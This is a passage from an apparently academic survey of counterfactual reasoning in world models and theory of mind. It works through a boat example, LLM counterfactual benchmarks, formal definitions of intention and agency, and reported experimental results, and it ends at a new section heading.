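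In the food-truck study, a researcher wrote down how a sensible agent would act. In AutoToM and thought-tracing, a language model instead estimates how likely an action would be, presumably from patterns in what people have written about one another. Those patterns are a plausible source for the shared assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer needs, and they could cover habits and weaknesses that no simple formula includes. But Bayes' rule can't correct a bad estimate of how people act. Zhang and colleagues report that the likelihoods can be inaccurate when several hypotheses are similar, and that AutoToM sometimes fails to recognise that a variable matters. These errors are harder to notice because AutoToM's score is higher when an answer is confident, whether or not it is correct.

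## How counterfactual reasoning differs from physical prediction

Like inverse planning, counterfactual reasoning starts by working backwards from what happened. It then changes one thing and works forwards again to find what would have happened instead. Yue and colleagues list it as an ability of mental world models. The easiest way to see what counterfactual reasoning adds to ordinary prediction is through an example about a boat, where nobody's beliefs are in question.

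### Three questions about one boat

A skipper sets a boat's motor, and a current that no instrument records also pushes the boat. The distance the boat moves in a minute is the sum of the two:

displacement = command + current

The current varies from trip to trip and averages 0, because it helps about as often as it hinders. On one trip the skipper gave command 2 and the boat moved 5 units.

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist whose theory of causation underlies most of this literature, distinguishes three levels of causal question. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) matches them with seeing, doing and imagining. Here is one question about command 4 at each level.

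| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association (seeing) | The logbook shows a trip with command 4. How far did the boat probably go? | 2 |
| Intervention (doing) | How far will the boat go if somebody sets the command to 4? | 4 |
| Counterfactual (imagining) | On the trip when command 2 moved the boat 5 units, how far would command 4 have moved it? | 7 |

The first answer assumes that the skipper can feel the current and mostly uses command 4 against an opposing one, so the current averages −2 on those trips. The logbook mixes the effect of the command with the skipper's reason for choosing it. If someone sets the command without regard to the current, the current averages 0 again and the best prediction is 4. The third answer concerns one particular trip. Command 2 moved the boat 5 units on that trip, so the current must have been 3, and command 4 would have moved the boat 7 units.

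An experimenter can find the second answer by setting the command at random on many trips and averaging the results. But this won't give the third answer, because each trip has a different current that nobody can reproduce.

### Abduction, action and prediction

The standard way to make these questions exact is a structural causal model, a set of equations that give each variable in terms of its causes and of unobserved background factors. Chen and colleagues write it in four parts: the background factors, the variables inside the model, the mechanisms that connect them, and a probability distribution over the background factors. The boat needs only three lines:

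- current = a random draw with mean 0
- command = the skipper's choice, which may depend on the current
- displacement = command + current

An intervention replaces one of these lines. To set the command to 4, which Pearl writes as do(command = 4), we replace the second line with "command = 4". The third line stays the same, because the current pushes the boat the same way whoever chose the command.

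A counterfactual takes three steps:

1. **Abduction** infers the background factors from what happened. The boat moved 5 units on command 2, so the current was 3.
2. **Action** makes the change. The command is now 4.
3. **Prediction** runs the altered equations with the background factors from the first step. The boat moves 4 + 3 = 7 units.

A fresh prediction for command 4 skips the first step, so it has to use the average current and gives 4.

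Abduction often leaves some uncertainty. If the skipper's reading of 5 units could be wrong by 1 in either direction, the current was somewhere between 2 and 4, and the boat would have moved between 6 and 8 units. The general formula averages over the possibilities:

P(Yₓ | e) = ∫ P(Yₓ | u) p(u | e) du

Yₓ is the outcome when an intervention sets X to x, e is the evidence about the actual case, and u is one possible set of background factors. The weights p(u | e) come from Bayes' rule, which Ben also used to infer a probable goal from an opened cabinet.

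### Keeping the hidden conditions the same

The inferred current has to stay the same in both versions of the trip. Chen and colleagues call this the same-world constraint, and it is easy to violate without noticing. Suppose a video generator produces one clip in which command 2 moves the boat 5 units and another in which command 4 moves it 3 units. Each clip is plausible on its own, since a current of 3 explains the first and a current of −1 explains the second. But anyone who compared them would conclude that the stronger command shortened the trip by 2 units, when with the same current it would have lengthened it by 2.

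Chen and colleagues give the example of a robot that grasps an object from a different direction. The change should affect how the object moves afterwards, but not its mass, its identity, the friction or the lighting. If a generator also makes the object lighter in the second clip, the difference between the clips no longer shows only the effect of the grasp. A viewer who judges each clip separately can't detect this, because each is plausible by itself. *World Models* (2026), a survey, applies the same requirement to models with an internal state, where both trajectories must start from the same inferred state and differ only in the action.

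The requirement also affects how researchers collect data. *CG-World* (2026), a dataset for training and testing world models, labels "action interventions" and "strict counterfactuals" separately. An action intervention changes an action from a fixed starting state and records what follows. A strict counterfactual starts from a complete record of a past episode and changes an action, state or mechanism, while holding fixed the episode's background conditions and all other mechanisms.

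### Counterfactual judgments about billiard balls

People reason this way about physical objects, apparently without being told to. In *Eye-Tracking Causality* (2017), Tobias Gerstenberg and colleagues showed people clips in which billiard ball A hits ball B, and asked whether A caused B to go through a gate or prevented it from doing so. As people watched, their eyes moved to where B would have gone if A had not been there. They also gave stronger causal judgments when they were more certain the outcome would have been different without A.

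In *What would have happened?* (2022), Gerstenberg tested whether predictions made in advance could explain those judgments equally well. He put a block in front of the gate and had it move during some of the clips. Before the block moves, a person who is asked whether B would go through the gate without A should say no, because the block is in the way. After watching it move, the same person should say that B would have gone through without A. People's judgments of whether A caused the outcome closely followed this second kind of answer, and the advance predictions did not account for them. As with the current on the boat's trip, a good answer has to include what the block did on that occasion.

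These experiments show that people use counterfactuals to understand objects that have no beliefs or goals. But they used very simple scenes and measured people's judgments of causes, so they don't show that people imagine alternatives to every physical event.

### Why better prediction is not enough

A machine can also reason counterfactually about physical objects, but it needs more than accurate predictions to do so. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that no world model trained only on ordinary records of actions and outcomes can determine what would have happened in an individual case, even with more data of the same kind or a larger model.

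In the boat example, suppose the current is equally likely to push with a given strength in either direction. At command 2, the displacement is 2 + current. At command 4, it is 4 + current in one world and 4 − current in another, perhaps because the boat's steering reverses the effect of the current at high power. Over many trips, both worlds produce the same spread of displacements at every command. But if command 2 moved the boat 5 units on a particular trip, command 4 would have moved it 7 units in the first world and only 1 in the second. The records contain only one outcome per trip, so they can't show which outcome at command 4 goes with which outcome at command 2. Choosing between the worlds requires some knowledge of how the current acts.

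Video generators turn random noise into frames, so a natural way to build counterfactuals into them is to let the noise represent the background factors. In *Twin Rollouts*, Ma, Shi and Xu (2026) propose generating two branches that share the same noise and differ only in the actions from a chosen moment onwards. Because the generator made the first branch itself, the noise is known and abduction is exact. But *Counterfactual World Models* shows that the same noise can represent different physical conditions under different actions without affecting any ordinary prediction. For example, noise that represents a current of 3 under one command could represent a current of −3 under another. Sharing noise therefore doesn't guarantee that the branches share physical conditions. Ma and colleagues propose checking the branches against a simulator that can replay the same moment with different actions,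 which would supply the missing information, but they have not yet run experiments.

### Reusing the prediction error

The method in *Counterfactual World Models* avoids having to infer the disturbance. It takes an ordinary world model, asks it for two predictions, and adds their difference to what really happened:

counterfactual outcome = observed outcome + prediction for the new action − prediction for the old action

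For the boat, this is 5 + 4 − 2 = 7. The world model predicts the effect of changing the command, and the observed outcome already includes the effect of the current. The method needs no further training and no pairs of outcomes under the same current.

The calculation is exact when the action and the disturbance add together. It goes wrong if the disturbance changes how strongly the action works. For example, a faulty motor in still water might multiply each command by an unpredictable amount that averages 1. If command 2 moved the boat 5 units, the multiplier was 2.5, so command 4 would have moved it 10 units, but the calculation would give 7.

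The paper lists the conditions that the method needs, with examples of where they hold and fail. The main ones are these.

| Condition | Where it holds | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Past actions depended only on what the model can observe, plus chance | An autopilot that steers by the same camera | A skipper who feels the current and steers against it |
| The records cover the action in question | Random use of the full rudder range | An autopilot that never turns hard |
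| The disturbance adds a force of its own | A gust of wind on a drone | A worn motor that delivers a fraction of the command |
| Nothing makes or breaks contact during the movement | An arm moving freely | A pusher that may or may not touch a block |
| The movement is short | Control many times per second | Long sequences of movement |
| The method works in suitable coordinates | Positions | Raw pixels |

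The condition about short movements comes from a mathematical bound. During a brief movement of duration h, the motor and the current each shift the boat by an amount roughly proportional to h. They affect each other only indirectly, for example when the motor carries the boat into a different current, and this effect is roughly proportional to h². The paper proves that the squared error, as a share of the variation the disturbance causes, is O(h²). For sufficiently short movements, halving the duration cuts the bound on this share to about a quarter. The paper also proves that no other method with the same information can guarantee a better rate for all such systems.

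How short is short enough depends on the system, and ordinary records can't settle it. The deciding quantity is the interaction ratio:

ρ = variance of (outcome under new action − outcome under old action) / variance of outcome under new action

Both variances are taken over the possible disturbances. When the world model's predictions are exact, reusing the error beats any prediction that ignores the outcome if ρ is below 1, but does worse if ρ is above 1. The ratio is 0 for the ordinary boat and 4 for the boat whose steering reverses the current.

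In the experiments, world models predicted what would happen in rendered simulations with hidden disturbances, such as a robot hand whose motors were slightly out of adjustment. The table gives the share of variation in the true counterfactual outcomes that each method explained on four simulators: a robot hand, a ball and cup, a robot arm and a vessel carrying liquid. A method that always guesses the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

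| Method | Counterfactual R² |
|---|---|
| Trained world model without the observed outcome | 38–46% |
| Exact simulator, averaged over possible disturbances | 49–51% |
| A copy of the observed outcome | 7–44% |
| Trained world model with the observed outcome | 86–96% |

The exact simulator scores only about 50% because it doesn't know which disturbance occurred, and the tests are designed so that the disturbance accounts for about half of the variation. When the researchers replaced the observed outcome with one from a different disturbance, the method's score fell to between −15% and 6%, so the gain comes from information about the particular case.

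The 86–96% result uses a component trained to read physical quantities such as positions from images. Without it, the correction still reached 73–94%. On a fifth simulator, which models an underwater vehicle, the method needed sixteen times as much data to reach 90–94%.

The failures also match the theory. In a task where a pusher may or may not hit a block, the method scored between −44% and 6% on the block's velocity, even with exact predictions from the simulator. Predictions that ignored the outcome scored 20–39%. The method also did worse than the plain world model when a fault multiplied the command. All the tests were simulated, with disturbances the researchers designed, so it is unclear how often real machines meet the conditions.

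### What separates prediction from counterfactual reasoning

Prediction and counterfactual reasoning ask different questions, and each can be about objects or about minds.

| | About objects | About minds |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | How far will the boat go at command 4? | Where will Anna look for her mug? |
| Counterfactual | How far would it have gone on that trip? | Where would Anna have looked had she seen Ben move the mug? |

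Yue and colleagues are therefore wrong if they mean that counterfactual reasoning separates mental world models from physical ones. The 2025 paper *World Models must live in Parallel Worlds* argues that AI agents also need counterfactual reasoning to act well in the physical world, because simulating alternatives would help them in unfamiliar situations. This somewhat overstates the need, because an agent that is choosing what to do next has no past episode to hold fixed and can often manage with interventions alone.

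A weaker version of the survey's claim is more plausible, namely that abduction is needed for nearly every counterfactual about a person but only for some counterfactuals about objects. As Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Executable Counterfactuals*, a counterfactual question becomes an ordinary intervention when nothing is hidden. If a gauge had shown that the current was 3, anyone could have added 4 to get the answer, 7, without abduction. Some physical systems can be observed this fully, whereas part of another person's mind is always hidden.

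Abduction, or inferring a hidden condition from what was observed, can also improve a forecast when that condition lasts, even if the system never imagines a different past. *Counterfactual World Models* tested this by reusing the observed error over three consecutive movements. The share of attempts that reached the goal rose from 4–25% to 11–51% when the same fault persisted, but changed by between −4 and 6 percentage points when a new disturbance occurred each time.

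### Tests that require all three steps

Many tests of counterfactual reasoning in AI leave out abduction because they state everything relevant in the question. Vashishtha and colleagues wrote short computer programs that contain a hidden number. One of them draws a number r between 2 and 8, then calculates a result from r and an input x:

- If x is 15 or less, the result is r − x.
- If x is above 15 and r is below 5, the result is x + r.
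- If x is above 15 and r is 5 or more, the result is r × x.

Suppose the program returned −4 for x = 10. What would it have returned for x = 20? From the first rule, we can infer that r was 6, so the third rule applies and the answer is 120. A fresh run with x = 20 could return anything from 22 to 160, depending on r. For comparison, Vashishtha and colleagues also asked an interventional version of each question, with the same program but with r revealed.

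The reported accuracy of strong models was 25–40% lower on the counterfactual version than on the interventional version. For three of the models, the table shows the percentage of counterfactual questions each answered completely correctly.

| Model | Short programs | Longer programs | Three hidden numbers | Programs with while-loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.6 | 32.9 | 41.7 | 4.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60.6 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 46.9 |
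| o4-mini | 76.2 | 90.2 | 42.3 | 74.4 |

The paper's text says that reasoning models such as o4-mini get less than half of the counterfactual coding questions right, but in its table this is true only of programs with three hidden numbers. The comparison between the two versions is also somewhat uneven, because a question has only one answer when r is known. When r is unknown, several values can fit the observed result, and a model has to list every answer that follows from them. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from incomplete lists rather than a failure to reason backwards.

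The models' written reasoning gives more direct evidence. Some models tried every possible value of the hidden number. Others got lost working through unnecessary cases, or assumed a value because the problem looked too hard, guessing the number instead of inferring it by abduction. Larger Qwen2.5 models calculated more accurately but were no better at following the three steps in order.

Training can improve counterfactual reasoning. Vashishtha and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on short programs with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Its score on these programs rose from 13.9% to 67.8%. On programs with three hidden numbers, which it had not seen in training, its score rose from 17.9% to 36.3%, and it also improved on word problems with a hidden cost. A version trained to imitate another model's solutions did nearly as well on short programs but reached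 only 23.3% with three hidden numbers. The reinforcement-trained model seems to have learned a procedure it could use on other kinds of problems, although it still made many calculation errors on programs with loops.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and later models are much better at programming. The results show that abduction can be a separate source of error, but they are weak evidence about how often today's best systems fail at it.

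### High scores without causal reasoning

CLADDER, a program released in 2023, generates yes-or-no questions at all three of Pearl's levels. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) used it to generate 9,866 new questions and found that current reasoning models regularly answer over 90% correctly. They then deleted the background conditions and the description of what causes what, which are needed to solve the questions by formal causal reasoning. The accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

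The questions contain shortcuts, and many can be answered just by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question contains "increase" or "decrease". A random forest, a simple statistical classifier, reached 87% using only superficial features of the text. Four language models that initially scored between 52% and 64% passed 80% after training on 2,000 examples. These shortcuts resemble the behaviour rule used to pick the shelf for Anna.

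Clarke and colleagues think the leading models probably learned such patterns from copies of CLADDER in their training data, but they can't confirm this because the developers don't publish that data. A model might also fill in a missing causal description with a sensible guess, since comparing two probabilities is reasonable when no other cause is mentioned. Under either explanation, a high score on CLADDER doesn't show that a model uses the causal information in the question.

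Clarke and colleagues also report that models with high scores on CLADDER do no better than chance on CounterBench, a newer set of questions with similar wording. This suggests that what they learned doesn't transfer, although a model that has to answer immediately may fail at a problem it could solve by working through the steps. According to Vashishtha and colleagues, CounterBench gives full information about the causes, so a model could get a perfect score without abduction.

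### Falling back on general knowledge

Another common error is to answer from what is usually true instead of what is true in the case described. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) tests this by changing facts in a database so that they contradict what a language model learned in training. When a question only required looking up one entry, GPT-5.4-Mini was equally accurate with the original and altered databases. With the altered database, its accuracy was 10.1 percentage points lower on questions that combined information and 18.9 points lower on the hardest questions. The model could evidently read the changed facts, but it didn't keep using them through a longer chain of reasoning. Stronger models had less trouble with the longer questions, but they also did worse with the altered facts.

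*Better Think Thrice* (2026) suggests that this happens because training data consists mostly of questions about the actual world. Models are trained on many descriptions of what usually follows from an event, but far fewer of what would follow if the event were different.

These tests state the altered facts, so the model has no hidden condition to infer. It only has to accept a change and follow its consequences, which are the last two of the three steps. The same is true of WhatIfBench, a set of 220 open questions such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become widespread. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, found that models often drifted from the premise or left gaps between a cause and its supposed effect. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1.

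These scores are hard to interpret because nobody knows what a world without smartphones would be like. Half of each score measures whether the answer clearly states the causal links it relies on, and the other half measures how well it covers a list of points written for that question. A model could therefore lose marks for a brief explanation even if its reasoning was sound. The judge was GPT-5.4, an earlier model from the same developer as the top scorer.

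Video models face the same difficulty with less explicit information. *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (2026), a survey of video generators that respond to a user's actions, concludes that these generators still rely mainly on statistical correlations. They can produce a convincing future in which the consequences don't follow from the action. *Distilling Counterfactual Reasoning from Language to Vision* (2025) introduces a question set for models that watch videos, with more than 700 videos and 3,000 questions. The simplest questions ask how changing one action would have affected the next. To answer them, a model has to decide whether the first action caused the second or merely came before it.

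A model may answer such a question wrongly because it did not see the event, rather than because it reasons poorly about counterfactuals. In *DMC-CF* (2026), another video test, GPT-5 and Claude 4 could not take video directly, so they received one frame every two seconds, up to 16 frames. Two billiard balls can collide and separate between two of those frames, and a model that missed the collision would have no evidence of what happened, let alone of what would have happened without the collision.

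## Counterfactual reasoning about other minds

Ben can work out where Anna would have looked if she had seen him move the mug by using the same three steps that worked for the boat, provided he has a causal model of Anna. In his model, what she sees affects what she believes, and her beliefs and goals together affect where she goes. Researchers often treat theory of mind as a causal model of this kind, partly because it can support prediction, planning, inference and counterfactual reasoning, according to *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026).

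Only the command could be changed in the boat's trip. Here, Ben can imagine changing the kitchen, what Anna saw, what she believed or what she wanted, and each change would have different consequences.

### Four ways to change the scene

In the actual scene, the mug is in the cabinet with the biscuits, and Anna goes to the shelf. Each row of the table changes one detail of this scene.

| Change | Where Anna probably goes | What else may follow |
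|---|---|---|
| The world: Ben puts the mug in the drawer while she looks out of the window | The shelf | She finds the mug in a different place if she keeps looking |
| What she saw: she watches him put it in the drawer | The drawer | She knows that Ben moved it |
| What she believes: she thinks it is in the drawer | The drawer | This depends on why she thinks so |
| What she wants: she is after a biscuit | The cabinet | Her belief about the mug stops mattering |

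Moving the mug to the drawer while she isn't looking doesn't change where she walks, just as moving it to the cabinet didn't. *CogToM* (2026), a set of theory-of-mind questions based on developmental psychology, covers two reasons for this. People may not know about something if they couldn't see it or if nobody told them about it.

Changing what Anna wants can mean changing a passing goal or a lasting preference. If Ben imagines that she wants a biscuit just this evening, he can leave everything before the phone call as it was. If he imagines that she has always preferred biscuits to tea, earlier evenings would have gone differently too, and there might be no biscuits left.

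### What Anna would have done

Suppose Ben wants to know what Anna would have done if she had watched him put the mug in the drawer. He starts with what she did. She went to the shelf, and by the inverse planning calculation this raises the probability that she wants the mug from 0.5 to 0.94. He then changes what she saw and keeps her goal the same. If she wants the mug, she now opens the drawer with probability 0.9, and if she wants a biscuit, with probability 0.05:

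P(drawer) = 0.94 × 0.9 + 0.06 × 0.05 ≈ 0.85

A prediction made without considering her walk to the shelf has to use the original probability of 0.5 for each goal, which gives 0.48. The difference comes entirely from what the walk showed about her goal.

Anna's walk doesn't always help Ben answer a counterfactual question about her. If she had watched the mug go into the cabinet, where the biscuits are, she would have opened the cabinet with probability 0.9 under either goal. Ben can therefore predict what she would have done without abduction, even though the question is about a mind.

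He has to keep more than her goal the same. Her walk to the shelf is evidence that she wanted the mug, but also that she went there out of habit, without thinking about where it was. Suppose he thinks there is a 0.2 chance that Anna acts out of habit and heads for the shelf with probability 0.9 whatever she knows or wants. Seeing her go there raises this chance to 0.37, and the probability that she would have opened the drawer falls from 0.85 to 0.55.

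The figure of 0.85 is also not a strict counterfactual, because Ben's calculation keeps Anna's goal but redraws the randomness in her choice, which gives her a new chance to open the wrong place by mistake.

Ben would have to decide what the randomness consists of in order to keep it the same. Suppose the circumstances of the evening determine in advance whether Anna will slip and where a slip will take her. The chance that she wanted the mug, did not know about the move and made no slip is 0.92, and in that case she would certainly have opened the drawer. In all other cases she reached the shelf by a slip and would have done so again. The probability that she would have opened the drawer is then 0.92 instead of 0.85.

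If Anna had seen Ben at the drawer, she would presumably have had different thoughts as she crossed the room, so there is little reason to expect the same slip. A fresh random draw seems more sensible here. But Ben can't tell which version is right by watching more evenings, because both predict the same behaviour on all of them. The boat with reversible steering had the same problem.

### Changing a belief without its evidence

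In a structural causal model, changing Anna's belief directly means replacing the equation that produces it. She now believes the mug is in the drawer, but everything that happened earlier stays the same, so she still remembers putting the mug on the shelf and hasn't seen anybody touch it.

This is enough to predict her next step, but not much more. A real person would soon wonder why she thought the mug was in the drawer, and might decide to trust her memory instead. A model that recomputes her belief from her memories at every step would also return to the belief they support, so the changed belief would last only one step. If the model instead held the changed belief fixed, it would describe someone who can't learn that the drawer is empty.

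The alternative is to change the evidence so that the belief follows from it. There are several ways to do this, with different consequences:

- Anna saw Ben put the mug in the drawer. She knows that he moved it and may ask him why.
- Ben told her it was there. She believes it only as far as she trusts him, and if the drawer turns out to be empty, she will trust him less.
- She misremembers where she put it. She has no idea that Ben was involved.

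In each case Anna probably goes to the drawer. Her later behaviour depends on how she came to believe it was there, so "What if she had believed it was in the drawer?" has no single answer beyond the first few seconds. It is usually better to ask what she would have done if she had seen something different, because that also specifies where her belief came from.

### Intention as a counterfactual

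Some researchers use counterfactuals to define mental terms as well as to ask about minds. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, propose roughly that a person who does something intends an outcome if she would not have done it had it made no difference to that outcome. Their definition compares two expected utilities, meaning the average value to the agent of what might happen:

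EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, with O set to the value it would have under a)

If the agent would do at least as well with an alternative action a′ as with the action she took, a, once the outcome O is guaranteed, then O was her reason for acting.

In the creaking floorboard example, suppose the mug is worth 10 to Anna, and the walk and the noise each subtract 1. Walking is then worth 8, and staying at the window is worth 0. If somebody guaranteed her the mug, staying would be worth 10 and she would stay, so she intends to get the mug. If somebody guaranteed the creak instead, staying would be worth −1 and she would still walk, so the creak is a foreseen side effect.

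People often act for more than one reason. If Anna goes to the cabinet for both the mug and a biscuit, guaranteeing either one might not keep her at the window, because she would still go for the other. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would remove her reason to go. That set includes the mug and the biscuit but not the creak, because leaving the creak out makes no difference.

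Judging an agent's intention takes counterfactual reasoning, which has to use the agent's own beliefs about the world. In an example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. An observer who used the true facts instead of Louis's beliefs would wrongly conclude that he did.

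### When the verdict depends on the model

The definition is less reliable when one outcome is closely tied to another. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. Whoever pulls the lever would also have pulled it if the side track had been empty, so the death is a side effect. In a variant, the side track loops back to the main one, and the trolley stops only because it hits the person there.

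Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner get two answers for the loop version of the trolley problem, depending on the model. If the model has separate variables for hitting the person and for the person's death, whoever pulls the lever intends the hit but not the death, but if it has a single variable for both, they intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest using the single variable when the agent can't imagine the hit without the death.

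This rule is reasonable, but an observer has to know how the agent divides up the situation before applying the definition. What counts as intended also depends on the alternative used for comparison. In another of their examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is having no job, but only to impress her if the alternative is a different job at the same pay.

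Logicians call a related difficulty the problem of side effects. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) explains that some logics of intention imply that a person who intends one thing also intends whatever follows from it. The problem remains even when the person knows that two statements are equivalent, since she may still intend only one of them. A causal definition handles the creak better because walking and creaking are separate events, so a model can change one without the other. A model can't do this with two descriptions that always go together.

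### An outcome that would have happened anyway

Suppose Ben has noticed that Anna wants her mug and would have brought it to her if she had stayed at the window. She would have got the mug either way, so a crude counterfactual test would imply that getting it wasn't why she walked over.

The definition avoids this mistake if it uses Anna's beliefs. She doesn't know about Ben's plan, so she believes that she won't get the mug if she stays. If she were guaranteed the mug, she would stay, so she intends to get it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat a famous case by Harry Frankfurt the same way. Jones poisons Smith, unaware that Black would otherwise have persuaded him to shoot Smith. They conclude that Jones intended the death, but they assign him less blame the more certain it was that Black would have succeeded.

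*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) revises Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention, partly because of outcomes that an agent can't influence. In one example, an algorithm recommends videos and earns a reward when the user keeps watching. Addictive videos keep the user watching, but sometimes the user falls asleep with the app on, which earns the algorithm even more. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count an outcome as intended only if it is the best one the agent considers possible. Their definition therefore implies that the algorithm intends only for the user to fall asleep with the app on, which it has no power to bring about.

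Ward and colleagues instead specify the circumstances in which an agent intends an outcome. They prove that an agent does not intentionally cause an outcome when the outcome would have been the same whatever the agent did, which gives the right answer for the sleeping user.

The account gives a stranger result if Anna thinks there is an even chance that Ben will bring the mug. Walking is still worth 8 to her and staying is now worth 5, so she walks. According to the account, she intentionally causes herself to have the mug only on evenings when Ben would have stayed put, even though she has the same thoughts and takes the same steps on evenings when he would have brought it. This makes sense as a description of what she brought about on purpose, but it is less convincing as a description of what she had in mind, which is what we need to predict her next move. If she finds the shelf empty,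 she will keep looking whether or not Ben would have brought the mug.

### Agents as systems that would adapt

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use a similar counterfactual to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently.

The simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and with probability 0.25 it slides the wrong way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If the experimenters usually put the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse learns this, it will start going left. By contrast, a rock that happens to block a pipe won't change if the pipe gets wider, so it is not an agent.

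The mouse has to learn about the change before it can adapt. Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes made before an agent chooses its policy from changes made afterwards, and the agent can adapt only to the earlier ones. Ben moved the mug behind Anna's back, too late for her to adapt. Her failure to adapt shows only that she didn't know about the move, not that she wasn't looking for the mug.

By this definition, a thermostat is not an agent, because it would go on switching the heater on in a cold room even if an engineer had rewired the heater to cool. The thermostat and its designers together do count as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room. Kenton and colleagues likewise count the process that trains a reinforcement learning system as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, because it no longer changes.

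This definition handles Anna's mug well. If she knew that Ben would bring it, she would stay at the window. The definition is less good at separating aims from side effects. If the creak woke a sleeping neighbour, Anna might take a longer route to avoid it. Her behaviour adapts to the noise, although making noise was never her aim. This shows that the noise matters to her, but an observer still has to work out whether she wants it, tolerates it or is trying to avoid it.

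### Testing intentions by changing the situation

Ward and colleagues turn their definition of intention into a behavioural test, in which the tester guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system acts differently. They prove that the test agrees with the definition if the system always acts optimally under every such change and changes its behaviour only when it gains something by doing so. Under these assumptions, the tester doesn't need to know the system's goals in advance. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's result that behaviour alone can't reveal preferences, because assuming optimal behaviour rules out an agent that acts against its own preferences.

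They apply the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put it directly in front of the character, the trained system ignored it and ran on to the end. The system behaved the same way even when the coin was guaranteed, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for the run. A system trained with coins in many places changed its route, which suggests that it was trying to get the coin.

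Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They told it to get a user to say "banana". It gave hints about yellow fruit, stopped when the user said the word, and kept hinting when the user said "apple". These are single demonstrations rather than repeated trials, but they show how to run the test on a system that people can only talk to.

Another demonstration went wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it and named the explosive. Under the test, this refusal implied that GPT-4 had been translating in order to teach him how to make it.

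Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case the added sentence changed something like a belief. Or naming the explosive may have shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm, which would be a change in something like a goal. The added sentence was meant only to guarantee an outcome, but it also gave GPT-4 evidence. Anyone who edits a story or a prompt to test for theory of mind faces this problem, because a reader draws conclusions from every sentence.

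### Counterfactual reflection in conversation

In *Silico-centric Theory of Mind*, Mukherjee and Chang (2024) tested whether a language model can reason about a copy of itself. They asked GPT-4-Turbo whether another system would need extra instructions for a test in which readers explain why characters say things that aren't literally true. GPT-4-Turbo answered such questions almost perfectly, so a copy should have managed without help. But GPT-4-Turbo wrote long instructions in all 250 trials, averaging 2,918 characters when the prompt didn't mention that the other system was a copy and 3,049 when it did.

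Mukherjee and Chang interpret this as a failure to work out what the copy would do without help. A simpler explanation is that models of that generation tended to write something when a prompt offered the chance, and giving instructions carried no penalty. The experiment doesn't distinguish a wrong belief about the copy from a habit of being helpful.

*ToM-agent* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that uses "what if" questions to revise its idea of a conversation partner. Two language models talk to each other, and one has hidden beliefs, desires and intentions. The other keeps three guesses about them, each with a level of confidence, and uses the best guess to predict what its partner will say next. It scores how well the prediction matches the real reply, from 0 to 1. Then it supposes that its guess was wrong, generates the reply that a different guess would have led to,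 and scores that too. It uses the comparison to revise its guesses.

A conversation succeeded if the partner judged within ten turns that the system had understood it. The table gives the share of successful conversations, based on 100 sampled dialogues. In the emotional support task, one model tries to comfort the other, and in the persuasion task it tries to persuade the other, for example to donate.

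| Version | Support, GPT-3.5 | Support, GPT-4 | Persuasion, GPT-3.5 | Persuasion, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tracking of mental states | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| One best guess | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Several guesses with ordinary reflection | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Several guesses with counterfactual reflection | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.55 |

The version with counterfactual reflection scores highest in every column. But comparing the last two rows isolates the effect of the "what if" step, and the gain there is only 1 to 5 points in three of the four columns. With about 100 conversations per version, differences of that size could easily be chance. Only the 14-point gain in persuasion with GPT-4 stands out. Success was also judged by the partner model, not by a person.

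The guesses themselves improved less evenly. Three people compared them with the partner's real mental states, and Yang and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of guesses that were right with the share of real states the system found. Two columns of their results appear to be swapped, so the figures here are the ones that fit the F1 formula. When GPT-4 used counterfactual reflection instead of a single best guess, its score rose from 0.36 to 0.46 for beliefs in the support task and from 0.39 to 0.51 for desires in the persuasion task. Its score for intentions hardly changed, going from 0.32 to 0.31 in one task and from 0.29 to 0.32 in the other.

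The "what if" step is also closer to inverse planning than to a counterfactual. The system considers what its partner would have said with a different belief in order to find out which belief the partner has. Ben does the same when he compares how likely Anna's walk is under each goal.

### Training on shuffled videos

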